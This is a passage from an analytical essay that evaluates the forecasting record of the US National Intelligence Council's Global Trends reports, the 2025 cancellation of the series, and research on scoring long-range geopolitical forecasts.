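The council had difficulty allowing for American policy. GT 2015 made the role of the United States one of its seven drivers, but treated the country mainly as a source of power and influence and did not cover what would happen if it invaded Iraq. Gordon told Pavgi that events as big as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan change the world, and the United States had chosen to start both. Defense One pointed out that in GT 2020 the council did not expect the country to reduce its role abroad voluntarily. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to stay out of domestic politics, but a forecast of world affairs that leaves out American choices misses a large part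 of the subject.

### Why the verdicts can't be combined

Nobody can average these reviews into a score for the series. The reviewers chose which statements to assess after the events, when they already knew which had held up. They also used different scales or none. Defense One's "partially right" has no equivalent in Pavgi's article, which gives most passages no explicit grade. François and Leprince's "broadly well judged" could cover a wide range of accuracy.

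None of the reviewers compared the council's record with a baseline, and a success rate is hard to judge without one. The Townhall columnist remarked that nobody knowingly goes to a doctor with a 60 percent cure rate, but that rate would be poor for appendicitis and excellent for pancreatic cancer.

This also applies to a forecast in GT 2015 that none of the reviewers mentioned. The National Intelligence Council gave a "better-than-even chance" of episodes of military confrontation and conflict in East Asia over the next 15 years, one of the few likelihoods it expressed in terms close to a number. Such episodes did occur. In 2010, for example, 46 sailors died when a South Korean warship sank, which an international investigation blamed on a North Korean torpedo. North Korea also shelled a South Korean island that year.

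The council's forecast was right but much too cautious. The previous 15 years had included a deadly clash between China and Vietnam in 1988, Chinese missile tests near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and a naval battle between the two Koreas in 1999, so the base rate was close to certainty. A reviewer without that baseline would mark the forecast as a success. If "better than even" means 60 percent, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, while someone who relied on the recent past and said 95 percent would have scored 0.0025.

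### China's rise

The council recognized early that China would matter, but it was unsure for years whether the country would become strong or fall apart. In GT 2010 it correctly judged that internal problems would prevent China from becoming the region's dominant military power by 2010, and that the dispute over Taiwan would probably continue without war.

GT 2015 described China's future as "fraught with unknowables". It cited experts who thought the economy could grow by 7 percent a year or more for many years, and growth averaged more than 9 percent from 2001 to 2015. But it wrote that economic and social pressures would increasingly challenge the regime's legitimacy, "and perhaps its survival". It set out two extremes, a disintegrating China and an aggressive one, and reported that most experts expected something in between. Almost any outcome would have fallen within that range, so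 Gordon's claim that the report got China fundamentally right is only partly justified.

The more specific judgments in GT 2015 are easier to grade. The council expected China's leaders to put the economy ahead of the armed forces. Military spending stayed near 2 percent of national output, which supports the forecast, although the economy grew so fast that the military budget still became enormous. The council also assumed that the influence of Communism and authoritarianism was weakening, a serious mistake that resembles its error about control of the internet. By 2015 Xi Jinping was running a more centralized and repressive government than his predecessors had.

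By 2004 the council was more confident. It compared the rise of China and India to that of Germany in the nineteenth century and the United States in the early twentieth. It also warned that Chinese nationalism and American fears could make US-China relations more hostile. Defense One counted the warning as a success but thought the council had put too much weight on India. The figures support this criticism, since China's economy was less than three times the size of India's in 2004 and more than five times as large in 2020.

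The council later shifted its emphasis to the limits of China's growth. *Key China Content from New NIC Report* (Erickson, 2021) collects passages from GT 2040 in which the council expected an ageing and shrinking population to hold back the economy. China's population began to fall in 2022, the year after publication. Demographers had expected this for some time, so the council deserves credit mainly for listening to them.

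### Terrorism and the Middle East

GT 2010 contains what is probably the series' worst sentence about terrorism, though neither review of the report quoted it. The council wrote that by 2010 "no country, no ideology, and no movement" would emerge on a global scale to threaten American interests. Osama bin Laden had already declared war on the United States in 1996. The council did expect hostile states to use terrorism more, and it thought that people seeking power in the Middle East would use the defence of Islam as a rallying cry. But it did not connect these ideas to a group that could act worldwide without a government's backing.

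The council came closer in GT 2015, published nine months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Washington Times called terrorism the report's biggest miss, saying that the council mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil. The council did mention that possibility. It expected indirect methods, used by terrorists and other adversaries, to become the main feature of most threats to "the US homeland", and it wrote that some terrorists would try to use chemical or biological weapons against the United States itself. It also named the Middle East and Southwest Asia as the most likely sources of anti-American terrorism and expected Afghanistan to remain a haven for terrorist groups.

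Still, an official who read all this in December 2000 would have had little reason to worry about hijackers in particular. The council had identified the source of the danger, but it mostly expected more attacks of the kind al-Qaeda had recently carried out. The sentence the newspaper quoted was about attacks on military and diplomatic facilities abroad, and al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and the destroyer USS Cole in October 2000. The council did add that American companies and citizens would increasingly be among the targets.

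By GT 2020, the council had the opposite problem, because everybody now expected more from al-Qaeda. GT 2020 predicted that looser groups, which used the internet to reach alienated young Muslims, would eclipse al-Qaeda. This was a good forecast, since the Islamic State group, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, seized Mosul in June 2014 and declared a caliphate. GT 2020 also included a fictional scenario about a new caliphate, but its founder was a young preacher moderate enough for the pope to approach him. Defense One's verdict of "partially right" seems fair for the forecast but too generous for the scenario.

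The Washington Times summarized GT 2030 as expecting Islamist terrorism to have mostly ended by 2030. Eighteen months later, the Islamic State captured Mosul. The forecast has four years left to run, but jihadist groups were still killing thousands of people a year in Africa's Sahel region in the mid-2020s.

The reviewers said little about the council's forecasts of revolt in the Middle East, some of which were better than the ones they discussed. In GT 2015 the council thought trends in the region pointed to more unrest. It listed the "Web-connected opposition" that later helped bring down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, but only as a possible surprise that might change the outlook for individual countries. That made sense given that it expected the internet in the region to "remain confined to a small elite". This prediction was wrong, as more than a third of Egyptians were online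 by 2015.

A less famous judgment in the same chapter was that Islamists could come to power where politics was opening up and the old secular elites had lost their appeal. An Islamist party won Tunisia's first free election in 2011, and a member of the Muslim Brotherhood became president of Egypt in 2012. The council wrote only that this "could" happen, but the judgment describes the cause and the result much more precisely than the line about the web does.

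### The 2008 financial crisis

No edition before 2008 forecast the financial crisis, although GT 2015 came closer than its critics acknowledged. NightWatch partly excused GT 2010, since bankers and investors had missed the crisis too and hardly anyone could have foreseen it in 1997. The Washington Times cited GT 2015's forecast of rapid growth as an example of extrapolating from a boom, but left out the council's warning about a sustained American downturn.

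But the council expected such a downturn to start differently. It pointed to America's large trade deficit and low savings, and feared that foreigners would lose confidence in the American economy. The actual crisis began with bad mortgages and spread through American and European banks. When the panic came, foreign money poured into US government bonds, and the dollar rose. The council had also warned about weak financial institutions, but in emerging markets rather than in New York or London. A bank regulator who acted on the report would therefore have been watching the wrong institutions.

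GT 2025 came too late to count as a forecast of the financial crisis. The council released it on 20 November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, according to the date on Fingar's *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis* (2008). Reviewers can still check its view of the consequences. *A grim two decades ahead* (domain-b, 2008) reports that the council saw the crisis as the start of a global economic rebalancing in which the dollar would become merely a "first among equals".

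The rebalancing continued, as China's growing share of the world economy shows, but the forecast about the dollar looks wrong. The dollar's share of the world's foreign-exchange reserves fell from about 64 percent at the end of 2008 to about 57 percent in 2025, which was still nearly three times the euro's share. The council probably assumed that a crisis that started in the United States would damage trust in the dollar, repeating its mistake in GT 2015.

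### Russia's decline and return to war

The council was mostly right that Russia would remain poor compared with the United States, but mostly wrong about what this would prevent Russia from doing. GT 2010 argued that Russia's capabilities would matter most, whatever its leaders wanted, and measured them more by economic resources than by military power. It concluded that Russia would be too weak to send its forces beyond its close neighbours. This was correct for 2010, since the war Russia fought in 2008 was against neighbouring Georgia. The council had also written that a nationalist Russia would most likely try to rebuild a sphere of influence over its neighbours, a much better forecast than the one The Washington Times quoted.

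GT 2015's "most likely outcome" for Russia was that it would remain internally weak and linked to the international system mainly through its permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Honest graders could disagree about almost every part of this judgment and those accompanying it.

| Judgment in GT 2015 | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Russia stays internally weak | Right: its economy was about a thirteenth the size of America's in 2015, and shrinking | Wrong: Moscow had regained control of the regions, and men lived about seven years longer than in 2000 |
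| Its main institutional link is the Security Council seat | Right: the G8 suspended Russia in 2014, and Russia used its veto over Crimea | Wrong: Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012 and belonged to the G20 |
| It can't project significant conventional power | Mostly right: it fought mainly in Ukraine, on its own border | Wrong: it seized Crimea and in September 2015 began bombing in Syria |
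| Whether it adjusts without upsetting the region is uncertain | Right: this allows for the war in Ukraine | No credit: this allows for peace as well |

The lenient grader counts the "most likely outcome" as having happened, and the strict grader does not. If "most likely" means 60 percent, the council's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 under the lenient grader and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 under the strict one. A 50 percent forecast would score 0.25, which is worse than the first score and better than the second. In its chapter on Eurasia, the council repeated the judgment with a plain "will be". If that means certainty, the score is a perfect 0 under the lenient grader and 1, the worst possible, under the strict one.

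The choice of economic measure matters too. The council calculated that even growth of 5 percent a year would leave Russia's economy less than a fifth the size of America's. This was easily true at market exchange rates, but by purchasing power Russia's economy was about a fifth the size of America's in 2015, even though its growth had averaged only about 4 percent.

The strict grader has the better case on the point that mattered most to the report's readers. A president who relied on GT 2015 would have expected Russia to use energy supplies to bully its neighbours. The council predicted that Putin would centralize power and try to regain influence over former Soviet republics, but mainly those in the south. The council considered Ukraine vulnerable chiefly because of its dependence on Russian energy. The lenient grader can reply that the council correctly expected Ukrainians to choose independence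 over a return to Russia's sphere of influence.

Reviewers' opinions of this forecast also changed with the news. When Pavgi wrote in December 2014, the rouble was collapsing, and Gordon told him that Russia was still a great power in decline, as the report had suggested. By 2017, after more than a year of Russian bombing in Syria, François and Leprince wrote that the council had underestimated Russia's conventional forces in particular.

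The National Intelligence Council made a clearer error in *Mapping the Global Future* (2004), which listed "retrenchment in Eurasia" among the changes already under way and called it improbable that Moscow would reassert control over former Soviet states. Defense One marked this as wrong in 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The council's critics also found Russia hard to predict. In the column that reviewed GT 2010, NightWatch forecast that Russia would have two French-built helicopter carriers by the end of the decade and that its navy would not lead a resurgent power. Fifteen months later, Russia annexed Crimea, the home of its Black Sea Fleet. France then cancelled the sale to Russia and sold both ships to Egypt.

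In GT 2040 the council finally separated Russia's strength from the harm it could do. RFE/RL's *U.S. Intel Report Predicts Russia Will Be A Declining But 'Disruptive Power'* reported in April 2021 that the council expected Russia to remain disruptive for two decades even as its influence declined. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine ten months later. Meyer argues in *Why intelligence based foresight has lacked impact* that many Western intelligence services had underestimated both how deeply Russian imperialism was rooted in the country's society and history and how able and willing Ukraine was to fight back. Neither error concerned the size of an economy, which the council had measured best.

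## What the National Intelligence Council concluded about its own reports

The council also reviewed its own work, usually in a box near the front of the next edition. It admitted some errors, including its failure to foresee the Asian financial crisis, but none of these reviews contains a count of hits and misses. Its best-known conclusion is that it tended to get the direction of change right but to underestimate the speed. The claim about direction holds up fairly well, but most of the council's own figures don't fit the claim about speed. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence was much harsher, cancelling the next edition and accusing its authors of pushing a political agenda.

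### Comparing one edition with the next

The National Intelligence Council wrote in a GT 2015 box called "Revisiting Global Trends 2010" that it had "tested" the first edition's judgments over the previous four years. It did this through briefings, conferences and speeches, where audiences challenged or confirmed those judgments. These exchanges could show only whether informed people agreed with the forecasts, most of which were still ten years from their end date.

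The council mostly listed changes of emphasis. It now thought that globalization, including trade rules and the spread of information technology, had far more influence than it had suggested in 1997. It gave more weight to governance, biotechnology and natural resources, and it added the United States as a driver because many countries were debating the effects of American dominance. The council made only one plain admission in the box, that GT 2010 "did not foresee the global financial crisis of 1997-98". Even so, its projections for East Asia stayed "fairly optimistic".

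The box omitted two forecasts that now look among the worst in GT 2010: that North Korea would be transformed, and that no movement would emerge to threaten American interests worldwide. The council had changed its mind about both, but someone who read only the new edition would not have learned that it had recently made these forecasts.

A revision can also make a forecast less accurate, as the council's did for the economy of sub-Saharan Africa. The council said its projections for the region were "even more dire" than before, because of AIDS and the continuing risk of war and humanitarian crises. The region's economies then grew by about 5 percent a year until 2014, and cheap drugs sharply reduced deaths from AIDS. Wars and humanitarian crises did continue in several countries.

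The council was at least willing to hear criticism. The Wilson Center published fourteen outside commentaries on GT 2015, and Ellen Laipson, then the council's acting chairman, answered them at length.

In GT 2025, published in 2008, the National Intelligence Council compared its outlook with that of GT 2020, published in 2004. In 2004 it had expected American dominance to continue and thought most major powers had given up trying to counterbalance it. By 2008 it expected a multipolar world with the United States as one of several important powers. In 2004 it had also judged that there was enough oil and gas in the ground and worried mainly about unstable producers and interrupted supplies, but by 2008 it treated energy scarcity as a driving force in world politics. The council conceded that it now saw more risk in the next 20 years than it had in 2004.

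The council did not explain in the comparison why its view of American power had changed so much. Eric Edelman, the Pentagon's policy chief until 2009, considered much of GT 2025 accurate but asked in a rival study what had changed so dramatically since 2004, according to National Defense Magazine's *American Götterdämerung Is a Perennial Pundit’s Game* (2010).

Part of the answer may be that the council had become willing to print more of what its staff believed. Mathew Burrows, the principal author of three editions from GT 2020 to GT 2030, recalled in *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community's latest reports* (2021) that "multipolarity" and American "relative decline" were taboo subjects "until we snuck them into" GT 2025. If he is right, GT 2020 did not fully reflect its drafters' opinions, and a score for its forecast of American primacy partly measures what the drafters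 felt free to write.

The older view on energy turned out to be better, because the shale boom ended the fear of scarcity. The council reversed itself again in GT 2030. David Adesnik, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* that the council had not acknowledged this second reversal. He thought GT 2025 had been more candid about which forecasts had become outdated.

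Adesnik also found the council's claims about American decline impossible to measure. In GT 2030, the council said that the era of American ascendancy was ending, but in the same paragraph it expected the country to remain "first among equals". It defined neither "hegemony" nor "unipolarity". The text supported both Politico's headline that the United States would lose its place as the sole superpower and another headline that it would remain a superpower.

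GT 2025 also has a box called "Long-Range Projections: A Cautionary Tale", where the council wrote that twentieth-century experts looking 20 years ahead often missed major events because they extended current trends in straight lines. Before 1914, for example, few people expected the scale of the coming slaughter or the fall of old empires. The council concluded that leaders matter a great deal and are the hardest to anticipate, and that rapid economic change tends to bring political instability. It also thought that rivalry between states had caused more upheaval than technology had, though it admitted having "oftentimes underestimated" technology.

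That admission is the only part of the box about the council's own record. The examples are all wars, depressions and collapses, which are the cases where straight-line projections fail. But for world population in 2015, the simple trend was more accurate than the council's more elaborate projection. The lesson about leaders is sound but hard to use, because an analyst who knew in 2008 that leaders would matter still had no way to foresee Xi Jinping's centralization of power or Donald Trump's election.

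### The study commissioned for GT 2030

Before it began work on GT 2030, the council commissioned an academic study of the four earlier editions and held a conference on how to correct their weaknesses. The council's summary of the study, *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, does not say who wrote it. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, has said it took part in the review and hosted a workshop for it. Stimson was not a complete outsider, since it had helped the council make contacts abroad for GT 2025 and supplied analysis for GT 2030. When GT 2030 came out, Adesnik noted that the full study wasn't available, so readers had only the passages the council chose to quote.

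The reviewers made six recommendations. The council wrote that it would let readers judge how well it had followed them.

| Subject | What the reviewers wanted | What the council did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | Consider how others would respond if American power declined or recovered | Gave the subject a chapter in GT 2030, with a scenario in which the country turns inward | Yes |
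| Main actors | Explain how states and nonstate groups relate to each other | Wrote a "Nonstate World" scenario for GT 2030, and analysed societies, states and the international system in turn in GT 2040 | Yes |
| Speed | Stop underestimating rates of change | Gave more detail on pace in GT 2030, and an earlier date for China's economy to become the largest | Yes, but the date now looks too early |
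| Crises | Develop a framework that connects shocks with trends | Listed eight "black swans" in GT 2030 | Partly |
| Ideology | Study small shifts in belief that change behaviour | Gave it more attention in GT 2030, and made ideas and identities a main trend in the 2017 edition | Yes |
| Indirect consequences | Trace second- and third-order effects, perhaps with war games | Admitted in GT 2040 that it had missed many such effects of a pandemic | Mostly not |

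Stimson thought GT 2030 reflected the advice on American power, speed and ideology. The advice on crises was harder to follow. The reviewers had asked how trends, discontinuities and crises affect one another, and the report's list of eight possible shocks only begins to answer that question.

The reviewers' most important finding was that the council judged the direction of change better than its speed. They wrote that the council "correctly foresaw the direction of the vectors: China up, Russia down", but China had become powerful faster than each edition expected. Reading all four editions left the reviewers with "a strong impression" that the council underestimated rates of change in general.

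Getting those two directions right took little skill, because anyone who assumed that existing trends would continue would have made the same predictions. When GT 2010 appeared, China's economy had been growing by roughly 10 percent a year for almost two decades, and Russia's had shrunk dramatically since the Soviet collapse. The prediction about Russia was also doubtful by the time of the review, since Russia's economy had grown by about 7 percent a year from 1999 to 2008. Adesnik pointed out that the council had been wrong about the direction in other cases too, including North Korea's future and the authority of Russia's central government.

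The numerical projections in GT 2015 allow a rough test of both halves of the finding. Of the thirteen that can be compared with later statistics, eleven forecast a rise or a fall. Nine of these had the right direction, counting small movements such as the slight fall in Russia's population. But the council expected too much change in six of the nine: the populations of Russia, Lagos and Mumbai, and demand for oil, gas and energy as a whole. It expected too little in the other three, the populations of the world, India and Pakistan. It also missed the rise in the real oil price.

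The reviewers were mainly interested in the power of states, and they may be right that the council was too cautious about it. They could not properly test this finding, because GT 2010 was the only one of the four editions whose horizon year had passed. But a forecaster who applied their advice to everything and raised every estimate of change would have made most of those projections worse.

China's economy illustrates the danger. In GT 2030, the first edition after the review, the council brought forward the date when China would have the world's largest economy, and at market exchange rates the new date now looks too early. The council may have been correcting the error its reviewers had found, or it may only have been extrapolating from recent growth.

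The council wrote much less about its next review. The introduction to GT 2040 lists an evaluation of earlier editions "for lessons learned" among the steps in preparing the report, but it does not describe the lessons. The council's admission about pandemics is the clearest sign of what it found.

### What Treverton and Burrows thought

Gregory Treverton chaired the National Intelligence Council during Barack Obama's second term, so he could check GT 2015 when its horizon year arrived. In a 2021 essay for the consulting firm SMA, he wrote that GT 2015 had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on straight-line projection. He recalled that globalization had looked rosy in the late 1990s and that he had made the same mistake. When he realized that his own book about intelligence took a happy view of globalization, he used the last chapter to ask what might upset it. He suggested a major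 terrorist attack on the United States and a global recession, both of which happened.

His diagnosis fits only some of the errors in GT 2015. It probably explains the forecast for Russia's population, but not the one for world economic growth, where a straight-line projection would have been more accurate. The council was too optimistic about growth, and that fault needs a different remedy.

Treverton also thought that GT 2040, despite its title, covered only the next five to ten years. He would have added "wild cards", such as the United States breaking apart, the use of a nuclear weapon, or the sudden collapse of Russia or Saudi Arabia. The reviewers had asked for something similar a decade earlier.

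According to Burrows, the council thought in the mid-1990s that describing trends was enough, because it took American leadership for granted. Ten years later it had decided that change was normal and that scenarios should be the core of the report. Burrows saw this as progress, and for policymakers it may have been, but it also made the reports harder to check. Adesnik noticed that forecasts as specific as the one about North Korea became less common after the first edition. The council's errors may have become less visible partly because it made fewer claims that could be proved wrong.

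Burrows calls two of the scenarios in GT 2020 "home runs" or close to it. One is about a new caliphate. In the other, "Pax Americana", a president has to deal with a public tired of policing the world. He concedes that other scenarios were less prescient. A generous reader could find more successes than he did among the twelve scenarios in his three editions. In "October Surprise", from GT 2025, for example, a hurricane hits New York and badly damages the stock exchange. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of the city in October 2012 and closed the exchange for two days, but did not badly damage it.

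Recollections of the reports can also be wrong. In a video interview about GT 2030, Burrows said that the council had been "very clear" since 2004 about its concerns over Europe, and that events after 2008 had proved it right. Adesnik checked this claim and found that GT 2020 did warn about Europe's shrinking workforce and expensive welfare programmes, but its main finding was that an enlarged Europe could gain influence. The council even asked whether Europe might become a superpower. Treverton credited GT 2020 with laying out "almost exactly" what happened with COVID-19, but that description fits the warning in GT 2025 much better, so he may have confused the two editions.

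The Stimson Center's summary of a talk by Burrows similarly credits the series with accurately predicting populism and COVID-19, although the council had expected populism mainly in Latin America and Asia. Claims of success from people who worked on the reports deserve some skepticism. Their criticisms are more valuable because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Burrows was disappointed that the scenarios in GT 2040 were mostly about whether China or the United States would prevail. He would have liked one about whether artificial intelligence would leave people with more power or less.

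The European Union's in-house security institute, EUISS, took a more direct approach to self-review in *What we got wrong*, which describes failed forecasts and suggests a cause for each. It attributes the belief that China would eventually become a democracy to status quo bias, and cites the EU's own 2012 global trends report as one place where that belief appeared. It also notes that futurists failed to anticipate women's role in the workforce, perhaps because most of them were men. A list of errors cannot give a success rate either, but it does show which forecasts failed.

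### The cancellation in 2025

The council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote Global Trends, had drafted an edition for 2025. On 20 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was abolishing the group as part of a cut to her office. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the office had employed nearly 2,000 people in February and would have about 1,300 after the reorganization.

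In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI justified the changes by saying that the group had neglected its purpose and that "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" had used it to promote a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the 2025 draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to spread views that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

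ODNI did not quote a passage from the draft or say which of the intelligence community's nine written standards for analysis the draft had broken. Among other things, the standards require analysts to explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and tell readers when a judgment has changed. The directive that contains them also requires analysis to be independent of political considerations, so conflict with a president's priorities cannot by itself be a breach.

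Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on their authors "offensive and wrong", according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Other former officials told The New York Times that they suspected the real objection was to the material on climate change, which conflicted with the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels.

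Paul Pillar, the former National Intelligence Officer who had praised the series for anticipating pandemics, wrote in The National Interest that the charge sounded "nonsensical" to anyone who knew the earlier reports. He argued that hardly any other intelligence product was as detached from current policy debates as these reports, because they looked far ahead and described problems without proposing solutions.

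Burrows's recollections suggest that Pillar's description is a little too innocent. Burrows wrote that the drafters deliberately opened GT 2020 with China and India and put terrorism at the back, when the Bush administration cared much more about terrorism and Iraq. They were trying to change a president's priorities, which is different from favouring a party, and their judgment about China was good. But it shows that a report without recommendations can still have a purpose its readers might resent.

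Neither Sullivan nor Pillar offered evidence from the 2025 draft. Pillar reasoned from earlier editions, which cannot prove that the new one was sound. Outsiders would need to see the text to settle the matter. But ODNI had the draft and made the accusation, so its failure to give even one example weakens its case more than the lack of evidence from the draft weakens the replies.

By then the council had already contradicted President Trump's claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua, judging in spring 2025 that it probably was not. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Gabbard fired the council's acting chairman and his deputy within days of the assessment's public release in May. The deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, had led the Strategic Futures Group when it produced GT 2040. Gabbard's deputy chief of staff called the officials "Biden holdovers"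 and said they had politicized intelligence. The dismissals make it harder to treat the decision to cancel the 2025 draft as purely technical, though they don't show what was in it.

### The council since the cancellation

The council still exists, with more duties and less independence. Gabbard moved it from CIA headquarters to ODNI's campus, and Just Security describes a new group that reportedly reviews sensitive assessments before the agencies formally coordinate them. ODNI also planned for the council to absorb some work from its centres on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats.

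The council's relations with the CIA broke down for a time. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025, which reduced the number that combined the agencies' views. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and by November the CIA was again taking part in some assessments.

No edition of Global Trends has appeared since GT 2040, which ODNI's *Download the Book* page still listed as the current one in May 2026. The intelligence community still publishes a yearly survey of threats, but ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which has a section on AI, mainly covers the following year.

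Burrows told The New York Times in 2021 that long-term planning needs a push from the executive branch. Reviving the series would also take time. On the old schedule, the next edition would come out around January 2029, for a new administration. GT 2015 took about fifteen months to prepare, so work on a 2029 edition would have to start by autumn 2027, under the administration that abolished the group. If the next president had to start from nothing, a new report would probably come out around spring 2030.

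## What studies of scored forecasts show by comparison

Nobody appears to have scored Global Trends numerically, which would require supplying the probabilities that the council left out. Studies that scored other forecasts have found that intelligence analysts and trained volunteers do well on events a few months ahead, and that specialists have shown skill over as long as 25 years on one slow-moving subject, the spread of nuclear weapons. It is much less certain how far these findings apply to a report that covers the whole world for 15 years, in words rather than probabilities.

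The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy looked into whether long-range forecasting works and found that most arguments on both sides rest on anecdotes, either old forecasts that look prescient or famous failures. Past forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, seldom come with probabilities, and usually lack a baseline. Global Trends has all three problems. The foundation would ideally use a series of experiments designed in advance, but testing 20-year forecasts this way would take 20 years.

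### Intelligence estimates

American intelligence agencies first tried to grade their own estimates in 1955. Over the next seven years they wrote about 150 "validity studies", which compared National Intelligence Estimates with later events. In most of these studies, they concluded that the main judgments had held up. But they gave no counts or percentages, seem to have had no standard method, and were critiquing estimates they had written themselves.

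The studies were more useful on errors. A 1958 review of estimates on the Soviet Union named three serious ones. The agencies had failed to foresee the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, Moscow's move into the Middle East in 1955, and the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe. The reviewer blamed resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc could change. Outside reviewers later found a similar weakness in Global Trends, which handled gradual change better than sudden change.

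The programme faded out around 1962, to the relief of Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates. In 1969 his former deputy, Abbot Smith, argued that a full count would not be worth the trouble. It would involve some 25,000 judgments, many of them hedged or conditional, and American policy might have changed the outcome of others. Many were also so easy that a high score would mean little. A one-year attempt to keep score in the 1970s supported his view. Half of the events were never resolved, and many of the others happened slightly differently from the forecast.

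Smith's objections apply to Global Trends with little change, but a Canadian study showed that an agency can get around some of them. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts that one assessment unit produced over about six years. The unit's analysts used a scale that assigned numbers to verbal terms. According to Policy Options, a judgment that two countries were "very unlikely" to start a war within six months counted as 1 in 10, and "almost certain" counted as 9 in 10.

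About 94 percent of the analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and their probabilities roughly matched how often the events happened. Where the two differed, the analysts were mostly underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. The council made the same kind of error when it gave military confrontation in East Asia a "better-than-even chance", although such confrontations had been common for years.

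Two reasons not to expect similar accuracy from Global Trends are that the Canadian analysts mostly looked months ahead and that they chose what to forecast. Wars between states are rare, so someone who knew nothing about the two countries in the first example could also have called a war within six months very unlikely. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but worried about comparing it with earlier research in which experts had done worse, because the two sets of forecasts were so different. The grading was also not fully independent, because Barnes had managed the unit's analysts.

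The follow-up study, Mandel and Barnes's *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), extracted 3,622 forecasts from reports meant to inform decisions, but could convert only 2,013 of them into probabilities. Those were again accurate and underconfident. The other 44 percent could not be scored this way, which is a problem for anyone who wants to score old reports. In Global Trends, the share that can't be scored would probably be higher.

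### Forecasting tournaments

The strongest evidence on short-range forecasting comes from a tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to future events, such as a country leaving the eurozone or a ruler losing power. According to Horowitz's *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*, IARPA asked about 100 to 150 questions a year. It fixed the wording and the resolution rules beforehand, so the teams could not choose easy questions or argue afterwards about what they had meant.

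A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won with the help of thousands of volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers the first two years, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. People who forecast well at first tended to continue to do well, which is hard to explain by luck. They were also more open-minded and knew more about politics than the others. Training in probability and working in teams both helped. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) puts the benefit of about an hour's training at roughly 10 percent.

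Michael Horowitz and Tetlock, two members of the winning team, compared the tournament with Global Trends in a 2012 Foreign Policy article, *Trending Upward*. They reported that the best combination of methods had beaten the simple average of everyone's forecasts by about 60 percent in the first year, enough to lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.08.

That figure is weak evidence of how accurate a 15-year forecast would be. Most of the questions resolved within a year, and the longest took about two. Participants could also change their forecasts as news came in, and their accuracy rose as the deadline approached. The council can't revise an edition after publishing it. It also has to decide which questions matter, which IARPA did for the tournament's participants.

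A finding about wording applies better to the council's reports. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from the tournament to the coarse categories that words such as "likely" imply. Rounding made them consistently less accurate, including those with longer horizons. So a forecaster who says 65 percent often knows something that "likely" leaves out. But the longest horizon in the data was far shorter than the council's, and the second digit of a probability may well be noise in a 15-year forecast.

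### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Only one study scores stated probabilities over a horizon close to the council's. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of experts how likely certain countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions would break away. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

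The first group had 13 members and the second 34. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally. Most participants finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, spending roughly a minute on each country. The Brier scores below are averages over all three horizons, and lower scores are better.

| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Specialists | Others | Same average rate for every question |
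|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 (12%) | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 (23%) | 0.097 | 0.092 | About 0.13 |

The last column is a hard baseline to beat, because it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The nuclear specialists still had less than half the baseline's error. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others.

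Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage. They beat the baseline, but everyone else beat it by slightly more. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast, about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. At 25 years, the border forecasts had an error score of about 0.15. Predicting no change anywhere would have scored 0.23, because always giving a probability of zero produces an error equal to the share of events that happen.

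Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge their study's weaknesses. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they describe the questions as easy and from a calm period. The scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so participants had to round small risks up to 10 percent or down to zero, and 65 percent of answers were zeros. The researchers judged the outcomes themselves, but they checked whether disputed cases affected the results. For example, counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' lead.

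For Global Trends, the results suggest that some long-range forecasts can be useful. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist could use in 1997. The council wrote about many slow processes of this kind, but it also forecast secession and state collapse, where specialist knowledge did not help. One such forecast was its mistaken judgment that Pakistan's government would probably lose control of much of the country.

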